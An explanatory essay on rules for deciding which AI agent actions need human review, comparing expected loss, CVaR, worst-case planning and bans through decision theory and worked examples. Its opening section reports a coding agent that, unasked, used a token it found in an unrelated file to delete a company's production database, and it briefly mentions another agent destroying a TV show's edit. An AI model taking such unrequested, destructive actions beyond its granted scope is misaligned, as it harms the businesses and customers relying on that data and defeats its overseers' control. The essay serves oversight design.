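# Expected loss and its rivals as rules for reviewing AI agent actions that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm

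## How expected-loss review works and where rare disasters strain it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and move money. Anyone who lets an agent do such things needs a review rule to determine which actions run at once, which wait for a person's approval and which the system refuses. Many review rules rest on expected loss, the probability that an action does harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If the expected loss is larger than the cost of a review, a person looks at the action first. Otherwise it goes ahead. For ordinary mistakes, this method takes little effort and is easy to defend. It is much less clear whether it works for an action that almost never goes wrong but could do enormous or permanent damage when it does.

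### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane, reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

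The agent got its access from a token (a string of characters that works as a password for software) that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete production data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token carried account-wide access, the broadest level available, and concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which level to pick.

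The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The volume's backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

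By 27 April Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway then extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo to deletions made by software command. The final damage was a great deal of emergency work and an outage, which Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, puts at 30 hours.

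PocketOS could not have known this at the time. Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee told that customer in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The size of the harm therefore depended on copies that PocketOS did not control and that Railway took days to confirm.

### The rule

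Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the size of the loss if it does, and c the review cost, which is what one review takes in reviewer time and delay. An action goes to review when

p × L > c

Running the action unreviewed has an expected loss of p × L. Reviewing it costs c, plus the expected loss from any faults the reviewer misses. Review is worthwhile only when that total is less than p × L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives this condition for checking financial documents.

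The idea is much older than AI agents. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote the court's opinion on a barge that broke loose from its pier with nobody aboard and sank. Under the test that lawyers take from the case, a boat owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the boat breaking loose multiplied by the damage it would do (Casebriefs, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*).

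Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold on probability, so a review is worthwhile when p exceeds c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) presents this as the standard cost-loss model and cites work from 1977 as a source. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold from the agent's side. An agent should hand a decision to a person when its probability of being right falls below 1 − c/L. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should therefore act alone only when it is at least 75% sure.

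The agent is a poor source for that probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and then decide whether to act on each prediction or escalate. Two models tended to act even when their accuracy was about 54%, while four others tended to escalate even at 91%. The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy and found it too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

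The plain rule also assumes that one unreviewed mistake does not cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a long run of similar actions and finds that, if errors do not spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm of one exceeds the review cost, and otherwise to review none. This changes when errors spread into later actions. In the paper's worked case, expected harm is 80% of the review cost, so the plain rule would review nothing, but the lowest-cost policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed.

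*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, splits expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. The severity term counts only what detection and repair fail to undo. L should likewise count only the residual loss, which is the loss left after every available recovery, refund or rollback. For the PocketOS deletion, this loss was modest if Railway had good copies and very large if it did not.

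Expected-loss review can also fail because the estimates put into it are wrong. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, its response was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but this mistake is easy to make when both volumes have the same name. A reviewer who relied on that guess would have set L near zero and allowed the deletion.

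### Three actions at a review cost of $2

Suppose that a review costs $2 and that an agent proposes the following actions. The figures are invented.

| Action | p | L | p × L | Outcome | Decision flips at L = c/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refund | 2% | $50 | $1 | Runs | $100 |
| Bulk deletion of records | 0.01% | $5 million | $500 | Goes to review | $20,000 |
| Permissions change on a system that many firms share | 1 in 10 million | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on L | $20 million |

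The refund runs without review, and the loss would have to be twice as large to change that. The bulk deletion goes to review, and would even if the $5 million estimate were more than 200 times too high. Rough estimates are enough to decide both cases, which is a large part of the rule's appeal.

Rough numbers do not help with the permissions change. If the worst it could do is cause a $10 million outage, its expected loss is $1 and it runs. If it could expose every connected firm at a cost of $50 million, its expected loss is $5 and it waits for a person. The decision changes at a worst-case loss of $20 million. There is no record of past failures to show whether the actual figure is above or below that, so the decision depends on someone's guess about the worst outcome.

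For a single action, $2 is a trivial price, so the firm should review the change. But an agent may take a million actions a year with equally remote chances of disaster. Reviewing them all would cost $2 million a year to guard against an event with roughly a 10% chance of happening that year. That is a bargain if the event would cost $200 million and a poor one if it would cost $5 million, so the firm still has to guess L. Reviewers also tire. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts click approve by reflex.

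The estimate of p is no more certain. A p of one in a million would move the flipping point to $2 million, and a firm probably couldn't distinguish that p from the earlier one using its approval statistics. Even a disaster that has happened is limited evidence of how probable it was. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, define expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the chance that the failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity. They set the $440 million equal to that product, with a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer that each software deployment had a 98% probability of failing. This treats one realised loss as if it were an average, when a firm with a 1% failure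 rate could have suffered the same loss.

The L in the formula is an average too. The full formula for expected loss multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its cost and adds the results. The $5 million for the bulk deletion might combine a 90% chance that the data can be restored from backups at almost no cost with a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, in which case no single deletion would cost $5 million.

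### Heavy tails, irreversible actions and ruin

People who worry about catastrophic agent actions tend to run together three features that can occur separately: a heavy tail, irreversibility and ruin.

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. With river floods, for example, a town pays for some wet cellars in most years, and then one flood costs more than the previous fifty years combined. Averaging the costs over a quiet decade would give a figure that was precise but far too low. A heavy tail therefore makes L hard to estimate. How hard depends on how quickly the probability of larger losses falls, which is measured by the tail index.

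An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give the example of a public message, whose readers still know what it said after its author deletes it. They set three conditions for truly restoring the earlier state. A full record of that state must exist, the person responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition even though the data came back, because Crane had to wait for Railway to act.

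Agents often have tools of this sort. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces past incidents to agents that could send emails, execute code and modify databases, and warns that tools for transferring cryptocurrency can do immediate, irreversible financial damage. Whether a good copy exists can matter more than the type of command. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case that at first looks much like PocketOS, but in which months of editing work were lost and a season cannot air.

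When harm is irreversible, a firm has no chance to correct it afterward. A firm can hold money in reserve to cover the loss from a bad refund, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can make good the theft of a dataset, because the thieves still have the data.

Ruin is a loss after which the person, firm or system that bears it cannot continue. A self-employed courier who wrecks an uninsured van, and cannot work without one, cannot earn the money to replace it. Knight Capital came close to ruin when it lost nearly all of its capital in those 45 minutes, and another company later acquired it. Expected-loss review is weak here because it averages over many actions. A loss of p × L per action is tolerable if the gains from other actions cover it over time, but a ruined firm can take no further actions to earn those gains.

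Each of these problems can occur without the others. An email to the wrong colleague is irreversible but usually causes only a little embarrassment. A loss of exactly $100,000 has no tail, yet it can bankrupt a small firm while barely affecting a bank. Mistaken payouts at an online marketplace may have a heavy tail and still be recoverable, if the recipients' banks return the money. Fixing one problem may therefore leave the others unsolved. Better data on the cost of floods, for example, would not have helped the courier.

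### Five rules for the same decision

Five rules are the main candidates for an action like the permissions change. Under expected loss, the firm keeps the formula, tries to count every outcome in L, and reviews the action when p × L exceeds c. Under conditional value at risk (CVaR), it judges the action by its average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies CVaR to chains of AI agents. Under worst-case planning, the firm picks the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Under a safety-first rule, it limits or minimises the probability of disaster before it considers speed, cost or convenience. Under a hard prohibition, it bans the whole class of action, and no benefit, argument or approval within the system can lift the ban. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework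 for AI Agent Design Patterns* works similarly, applying its "deny" rules before any request can reach a person.

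## The case for expected loss with a complete estimate of harm

Defenders of expected loss accept that a firm using it can badly misjudge a rare disaster, but they think the mistake is then in L. Suppose someone at PocketOS had priced the deletion of a storage volume at the engineering time needed to restore it. That price leaves out the rental firms' lost bookings, the customers waiting at their counters, and the chance that those firms would take their business elsewhere. An action with a 1% chance of causing $100 of engineering work has an expected loss of $1. A review costs $2, so the action runs without one. If the same mistake would also cost other people $50,000, the expected loss is $501, and a person reviews the action before it runs. On this view, the firm can keep its rule but needs to count more kinds of harm.

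### The axioms behind the rule

The best-known argument for averaging in this way is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They showed that if a person's preferences among risky options meet four conditions, that person chooses as if they assigned a number to each outcome and picked the option with the best probability-weighted average.

Completeness means that, given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into both options does not change which one the person prefers. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which they are indifferent between a gamble on A or C and getting B for certain.

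The numbers in the theorem measure how bad an outcome is for the person choosing, which may differ from its cost in money. Continuity also provides a way to find them. If a firm is indifferent between paying $20,000 for certain and running a 1-in-1,000 risk of bankruptcy, bankruptcy counts as a $20 million loss, regardless of the loss recorded in its accounts.

Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, though most decision theorists think a person should at least be able to fill any gaps in their preferences consistently. But the dispute over catastrophes is mainly about continuity. Worst-case planning, hard prohibitions and strict safety-first rules all violate it, because they treat some outcomes as too bad to risk for an ordinary gain, however small the probability. CVaR satisfies continuity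 but violates independence. Someone who looks only at the worst 1% of cases prefers a certain loss of $10 to a certain loss of $20. If both options also carry a 5% chance of losing $1 million, that person is indifferent, because that loss fills the whole worst 1%.

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, illustrates the objection with a person who has a very high lifetime income. Continuity implies that this person should accept some chance of having no income in return for a likely gain of one dollar a year. Many people find that absurd. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* gives the typical answer that the chance can be as small as anyone likes, say one in 10^1000. Stefánsson also considers the observation that people will cross a road again to pick up a £5 note, although a car might kill them. He points out that this does not show that leaving the note would be irrational.

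He has a better argument for continuity. It uses a ladder of outcomes, each slightly worse than the one above, with disaster at the bottom. It assumes that a person would accept a small enough risk of dropping one rung for a good chance of climbing one, and would also accept a slightly worse bad outcome if it became sufficiently less likely. Repeating the second trade makes the bad outcome worse and less likely each time, until it is the disaster. By transitivity, the person must then accept some risk of disaster for a good chance of climbing one rung.

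To avoid this conclusion, the person has to pick a rung below which no fall in probability makes up for a slightly worse outcome. Stefánsson shows that this position is consistent. For a firm, however, it could mean trading off a loss of $9,999,999 against other goals while refusing to trade off a loss of $10 million. That is hard to defend unless crossing the line has a distinct consequence, such as bankruptcy.

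In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) criticizes a continuity condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow used. She proves that if there is a cap on how bad an outcome can be, the condition makes choices insensitive to rare events. Whenever a person prefers one option to another, there is some probability so small that making the outcome of any rarer event worse, however terribly, would not change the preference. She proposes adding a separate term for extreme outcomes to the average. A defender of expected loss can reply that the cutoff depends on the decision. If a review costs $2 and the loss would be $50 million, a 1 in 10 million chance of that loss still matters, because the expected loss is $5.

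### What a reviewer's time buys

Expected loss measures a $50 refund and a $5 million deletion on the same scale, so a firm can assign reviewers to the actions where they prevent the most harm per minute. Suppose a bulk deletion has an expected loss of $500 and takes 15 minutes to check, while an email containing a contract has an expected loss of $40 and takes one minute. If reviewers catch nine faults in ten, checking deletions prevents $30 of expected loss per minute and checking emails prevents $36. The firm should therefore check the emails first, even though a bad deletion would be far more expensive.

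*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, proves a simpler version in which a firm can do a fixed number of reviews. The cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected savings. Each further review then saves no more than the one before, so the firm can work out what an extra reviewer would be worth. *Every pooling rule has its world* shows that the true probability gives the lowest avoidable cost at every ratio of review cost to loss, so departments with very different stakes can use the same estimate.

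These savings depend on reviewers noticing faults. With r as the probability that a fault remains after review, the condition from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* is

c + r × L < p × L

When L is enormous, c hardly matters, and the review is worthwhile only if r is lower than p. If a permissions change has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing disaster, the reviewer must lower that chance, and someone who approves requests by reflex will not. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as becoming less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many they have already handled. Each review then affects the value of the next, so a simple ranking of cases no longer works. But a firm can still include tired reviewers' mistakes in the expected loss.

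Expected losses also add up across actions, which makes them easy to budget for. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds, each with a 2% chance of losing $50, the expected total is $10,000. If the mistakes are independent, the actual total will fall between about $8,600 and $11,400 roughly 95% of the time. If a single bug would make all the refunds wrong at once, the expected total is still $10,000, but it predicts the actual loss much less well, because the firm has a 2% chance of losing $500,000 and otherwise loses nothing.

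Expected losses are harder to add up for disasters that would affect a whole society. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when there are several potential catastrophes, even if it would work for each one alone. A project to avert a catastrophe of that size changes how much people have left to spend, which changes the value of the other projects.

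### From a fault to a loss

The formula that Srivastava and Sah applied to Knight Capital separates a system's faults from the lack of control that lets them do harm:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and automation level) × average severity

They give a system three scores from 0 to 1 for its freedom from human control, based on who makes the decision, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly anyone would detect a failure. The highest score becomes the automation level, so a person's approval at the start does not make up for having no way to stop the system later. If every failure that the system carries out does harm, the middle factor is the probability that it carries out a failure. A firm can lower this probability by, for example, making the system faster to halt.

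Their worked example is a lender whose AI system decides 1,000 credit applications a month. Some technical failure affects 3% of decisions. With little oversight, 85% of those failures take effect, and each costs an average of $50,000 in fines, legal fees and damage to the lender's reputation. The expected loss per decision is

0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275

or about $1.3 million a month. If people review all approvals above $10,000 and only 15% of failures still take effect, the expected loss falls to $225 per decision. The reviews cost $100,000 a month and save $1,050,000. Halving the failure rate without adding any review would leave an expected loss of about $638 per decision, so in this case the lender gains more from better oversight than from a better model.

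The numbers are invented, and Srivastava and Sah leave it to others to test the formula on real incidents. They also assume that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails, but concede that this may have been false at Knight Capital, where heavy automation could have discouraged testing.

An estimate of average severity can leave out a rare catastrophe. Suppose one harmful failure in 10,000 cost the lender $500 million. That would add $50,000 to the average and double the expected loss. Without review, the lender has about 25 harmful failures a month, so it would see such a disaster about once in 33 years. It could keep perfect records for decades and still miss half of its expected loss. The formula handles this correctly if someone thinks to include the disaster.

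### How to price a disaster

A loss of $5 million may be more than five times as bad as a loss of $1 million, because it leaves the firm with less to recover with. Defenders allow for this with a loss function that rises faster than money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing wealth by its logarithm. For a firm with $10 million, his scale gives these values:

| Money lost | Counts as |
|---|---|
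| $100,000 | $100,500 |
| $5 million | $6.9 million |
| $9 million | $23 million |
| $9.9 million | $46 million |

On this scale, losing the entire $10 million would be infinitely bad. Expected loss would then prohibit the firm from taking any action with a chance of ruin, however large the gain. Defenders therefore treat ruin as a large but finite loss. Chichilnisky notes that a bound of this kind is a standard requirement, since without one some gambles have infinite value.

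One way to choose that value is to count the firm's whole future as lost. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the American judge Richard Posner gives the present value of a dollar a year forever as 1 divided by the discount rate. A firm that earns $2 million a year would be worth $50 million at a 4% rate and $200 million at 1%.

The wide range may not matter, because both values are above the $20 million at which the permissions change goes to review. Trying different figures like this is called sensitivity analysis. If every reasonable L leads to the same decision, nobody needs to settle the exact figure. If the decision changes, the firm knows which number to investigate.

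### Posner on asteroids and colliders

Posner extended cost-benefit analysis to risks that could end civilisation in *Catastrophe* (2004). He opens *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) with a milder case, a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, enough to justify warning systems and public education. Moving people away from the coast would cost more than it saved in most places.

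For asteroids, Posner divides what a government spends on prevention by the loss an impact would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. Parson (2007) goes through the figures in *The Big One*, a critical review of Posner's book. An asteroid two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss Posner values at $3,000 trillion. The $4 million a year then spent on the risk implied a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 million, whereas the estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that spending should rise, and Parson agrees. Both recognise that the ratio of spending to loss is only a clue, because the right amount to spend depends on how much risk the next dollar removes.

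Posner's other main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions would create a form of matter that converted the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner priced extinction at $600 trillion, counting six billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubling the total for future people who would never be born. At a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year. Parson calculated that including this cost turned a $400 million surplus over the collider's life into a $100 million deficit.

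Parson then shows how easily the answer changes. One risk assessment put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, which cuts the cost of the risk to $10 million, and the collider passes. But $50,000 is a low value for a life, and he says a conventional figure would multiply the cost of extinction by 40 to 100. Even at the lower probability, the risk would then cost between $400 million and $1 billion, and the collider would break even at best.

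It is also unclear how much of the future a complete L should include. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that policies built on the value of all future generations would impose extreme costs on people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk. It adds that many precautions pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway.

Parson doubts that such calculations make a decision like the collider's more rational, and suspects that people would construct the numbers to justify a choice they had already made. That seems right for the collider, where the calculation did little more than identify what people disagreed about. This kind of calculation worked for asteroids because astronomers can count them. Most of an AI agent's actions are more like the asteroid case, since a firm has records of thousands of refunds, but the permissions change is more like the collider.

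### Estimates inside the other rules

Defenders of expected loss answer that changing the rule does not remove the guesses. Calculating CVaR requires an estimate of how large the losses are in the worst 1% of cases, and someone has to choose the 1%. A firm that plans for the worst plausible outcome must decide which outcomes are too improbable to count. A safety-first limit on the probability of disaster requires an estimate of that probability and a definition of disaster.

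Systems for controlling agents show the same dependence. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a set limit and the chance of a loss above that limit is small enough, so the gate needs estimates of both. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes an approval gate that starts with a list of forbidden actions but also classifies actions by their reversibility and potential damage. The paper calls accurate classification critical.

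Posner's backward calculation can show the estimate implied by a ban. Suppose a firm forbids a bulk deletion that would save it $10,000, because the deletion might cause a $5 million loss. The ban makes sense on expected loss only if the chance of that loss is at least 0.2%. If the firm's engineers think the chance is 0.01%, the firm is acting as though the loss were at least 20 times as likely as they believe, or at least 20 times as large.

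This is a good argument against the claim that a ban involves no judgement about probability or harm, but it does not show that all rules need equally precise estimates. People writing a ban have to judge only once that a class of actions is dangerous enough to prohibit, and they can do so before a hurried reviewer has any reason to understate the danger. A defender of expected loss can count that protection as a benefit when comparing whole policies, and may find that the ban has the lowest expected loss.

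### A finite average and usable probabilities

The case for expected loss assumes that the average loss is finite. If very large losses are common enough, the average is infinite and p × L cannot rank the options. A cap on L prevents this, but the choice of cap may then determine the ranking.

The firm also needs probabilities good enough to tell whether p × L is above or below c. If a permissions change could cause a $50 million loss and costs $2 to review, the firm would have to know whether the chance of that loss is above or below 1 in 25 million. Posner concedes that nobody can assign a probability to sudden, catastrophic global warming, though he still thinks it prudent to speed up the search for cleaner energy.

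## The case for averaging the worst outcomes with conditional value at risk

Expected loss treats a certain loss of $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million as equally bad. A firm with $500,000 in the bank would consider the second worse, because it can pay $1,000 out of a week's income but could not survive losing $1 million. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two risks by averaging only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same problem in training language models, where a model's very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones if developers limit only average harmfulness.

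### Value at risk and the average beyond it

CVaR builds on value at risk, the loss exceeded only in a stated worst fraction α of cases. Formally, value at risk is the smallest amount t for which the chance of losing t or less is at least 1 − α. If an agent's losses exceed $40,000 on 1% of days, its 1% value at risk is $40,000 a day. That figure is the same whether the loss on those days is $41,000 or $41 million. CVaR is the average loss over that worst 1% of days.

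It is tempting to calculate CVaR by averaging every loss at or above the value at risk. This goes wrong for agents, because most of their actions cost nothing. With a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million, the 1% value at risk is zero. Every outcome is at or above zero, so the average is just the expected loss of $1,000. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that avoids the problem:

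CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + E[(L − t)₊] / α ]

Here E means the average over all outcomes, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds t, or zero if it does not. In the example, t = 0 gives $1,000 / 0.01 = $100,000. Raising t to $100,000 gives $100,000 + $900 / 0.01 = $190,000, and no other t gives a lower result than t = 0. The CVaR is therefore $100,000, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases: the 0.1% in which the firm loses $1 million and another 0.9% in which it loses nothing.

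Expected loss and CVaR can disagree about which of two actions is worse:

| Action | Expected loss | CVaR of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of losing $1 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Certain loss of $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

A firm that minimises expected loss takes the gamble and saves $500 on average, while one that minimises CVaR pays the $1,500. Paying is sensible if losing $1 million would close the firm. It makes less sense for a company with billions in reserve and thousands of unrelated choices like this one, because it would pay an extra $500 each time to avoid losses it could easily absorb.

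### Why bank regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold, used to base its market-risk rules on value at risk. According to the committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), that measure ignored losses with less than a 1% chance. This gave banks an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but disastrous in rare ones.

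A firm that limited its agents' value at risk would create the same incentive. If an action has a 0.9% chance of losing $10 million, its 1% value at risk is zero, and it stays zero if the possible loss grows to $100 million. Its 1% CVaR rises from $9 million to $90 million.

In 2016, the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, in its main calculation. Its *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall daily over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They must also calibrate it to the 12 months of market stress that would have hurt them most, drawn from a record going back at least to 2007. Otherwise, a bank could average the worst days of a calm decade and miss what happens in a crisis. For risks with too little market data, banks use a separate stress scenario, and if the supervisor accepts none, they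 must assume the maximum possible loss. Companies that run AI agents have a far thinner record of past crises than banks do, so they would need these fallbacks far more often.

Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, criticized the change, arguing in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that nobody can properly check expected shortfall against later losses.

### Four properties of a coherent measure

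Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it has four properties. Monotonicity means that an action counts as at least as risky as another if it causes at least as much loss in every possible outcome. Translation invariance means that adding a sure loss of $100 raises the risk by exactly $100. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the risk of two activities together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes this as the requirement that diversifying "should not increase" overall risk.

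CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose two teams each run an agent with an independent 0.9% chance of losing $1 million. Each team's 1% value at risk is zero. The chance that at least one agent fails is about 1.8%, so the value at risk for both together is $1 million. Each team's CVaR is $900,000, and the CVaR for both together is about $1,008,000, well below the sum of $1.8 million.

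If a firm gives each team its own CVaR limit and every team stays within it, the firm's total CVaR cannot exceed the sum of the limits. With value at risk, every team could report zero while the firm as a whole was in serious danger.

Positive homogeneity, the requirement that doubling every loss doubles the measured risk, is harder to defend. Doubling a loss can more than double the harm if the larger loss bankrupts the firm, and CVaR captures this only if the firm measures losses on a scale such as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility.

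### One rare action and a whole day's actions

CVaR adds less than it seems to when a firm applies it to one action at a time. Suppose harm has probability p, no larger than the chosen fraction α, and every other outcome costs nothing. The worst α of cases then contains all of the harm, and harmless cases fill the rest. The average over those cases is

CVaR = p × L / α

This is the expected loss divided by a constant. If α is 1%, every such action has a CVaR of exactly 100 times its expected loss, so the two measures rank these actions in the same order. The three actions from the opening example look like this, if the permissions change could cost $50 million:

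| Action | p | L | Expected loss | CVaR of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refund | 2% | $50 | $1 | $50 |
| Bulk deletion of records | 0.01% | $5 million | $500 | $50,000 |
| Permissions change | 1 in 10 million | $50 million | $5 | $500 |

The refund has a smaller multiple because it goes wrong more than 1% of the time, so every outcome in its worst 1% is a $50 loss.

If the firm keeps its $2 threshold and compares it with CVaR, the permissions change goes to review once its possible loss exceeds $200,000, instead of $20 million. That is much more cautious, but the firm could get the same caution by counting every rare loss as 100 times larger. The firm would also start reviewing $50 refunds. If it raised the threshold to $200 to avoid this, it would make the same decisions on all three actions as it did originally.

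CVaR can also miss differences in how large the harm might be. The worst 1% of cases includes every bad deletion, so the CVaR of the bulk deletion is $50,000 whether every bad deletion costs $5 million or one in ten costs $50 million and the rest almost nothing. Averaging only the worst 1 in 100,000 cases would give $5 million in the first scenario and $50 million in the second, but the firm would then need reliable estimates of events that rare.

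A firm learns much more from CVaR when it applies it to the total loss from many actions. The batch of 10,000 refunds described earlier has an expected loss of $10,000 whether the mistakes are independent or all come from a single bug. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases, however, is about $11,900 if the mistakes are independent and $500,000 if they come from the same bug. A firm could therefore keep using expected loss to decide whether to check a particular refund, and use the CVaR of the daily total to decide how many refunds the agent may issue before someone checks for a common fault.

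### Power-law losses

For many heavy-tailed losses, mathematicians use the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of losing more than x is

(m / x)^a

where m is the smallest loss and a is the tail index. A lower a means that the chance of a very large loss falls more slowly. Setting this chance equal to α gives a value at risk of m × α^(−1/a). Averaging the losses beyond that point gives, for a above 1,

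CVaR = value at risk × a / (a − 1)

If the smallest loss is $1,000 and the firm looks at the worst 1% of cases, the results are:

| Tail index | Value at risk | Multiplier | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 1.1 | About $66,000 | 11 | About $724,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | Infinite | Infinite |

Value at risk increases only moderately between the last two rows, while CVaR shows the danger much sooner. But CVaR is infinite at a tail index of 1 or below, so, like expected loss, it can't rank the options there unless losses are capped.

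Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, list several kinds of catastrophic loss whose estimated tail indices are this low. They prove that when such losses are independent, splitting one exposure among several of them raises the chance of exceeding any given total. If losses from AI agents followed this pattern, spreading a company's work over more agents would increase its risk rather than reduce it.

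CVaR is still hard to estimate from data when the index is only slightly above 1. Mulumudi and colleagues show that a single observation can change which option has the lowest estimated CVaR, even when one option is clearly the best.

### CVaR as limited distrust of the probabilities

CVaR can also be derived as a worst-case expected loss, which may be the best argument for using it on single actions. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that CVaR equals the highest expected loss an opponent could produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities, if the opponent can multiply each probability by at most 1/α and must keep their sum at 1.

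When CVaR averages the worst 1% of outcomes, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 100. Raising a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million to 10% makes the expected loss $100,000, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. So a firm that thinks its estimate of p might be too low by a factor of up to 100 has a reason to use the 1% CVaR. This makes the rule a good fit for the permissions change, whose p is little more than a guess.

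CVaR equals the expected loss when α is 100%, because the opponent then cannot change the probabilities. As α approaches zero, the opponent can make any possible outcome almost certain, so CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. However small α is, CVaR leaves out any outcome that the firm never thought to include, because that outcome has a probability of zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

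### Time inconsistency

Agents work in steps, and a reviewer using CVaR can approve a plan at the start and reject it halfway through. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server, with a 1% chance of hitting a fault. If a fault occurs, the agent can either undo its work, which always costs $10,000, or attempt a repair that succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise destroys data worth $500,000.

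Before the agent starts, the worst 1% of cases are those with a fault. In those cases, undoing the work costs $10,000 and attempting the repair costs $5,000 on average, so CVaR favours planning to repair. Once the fault has happened, the worst 1% of the remaining cases are those in which the repair fails. The repair now has a CVaR of $500,000, against $10,000 for undoing the work, so CVaR favours undoing it. The choice reverses even though the agent has only reached a situation it planned for. Expected loss favours the repair at both points.

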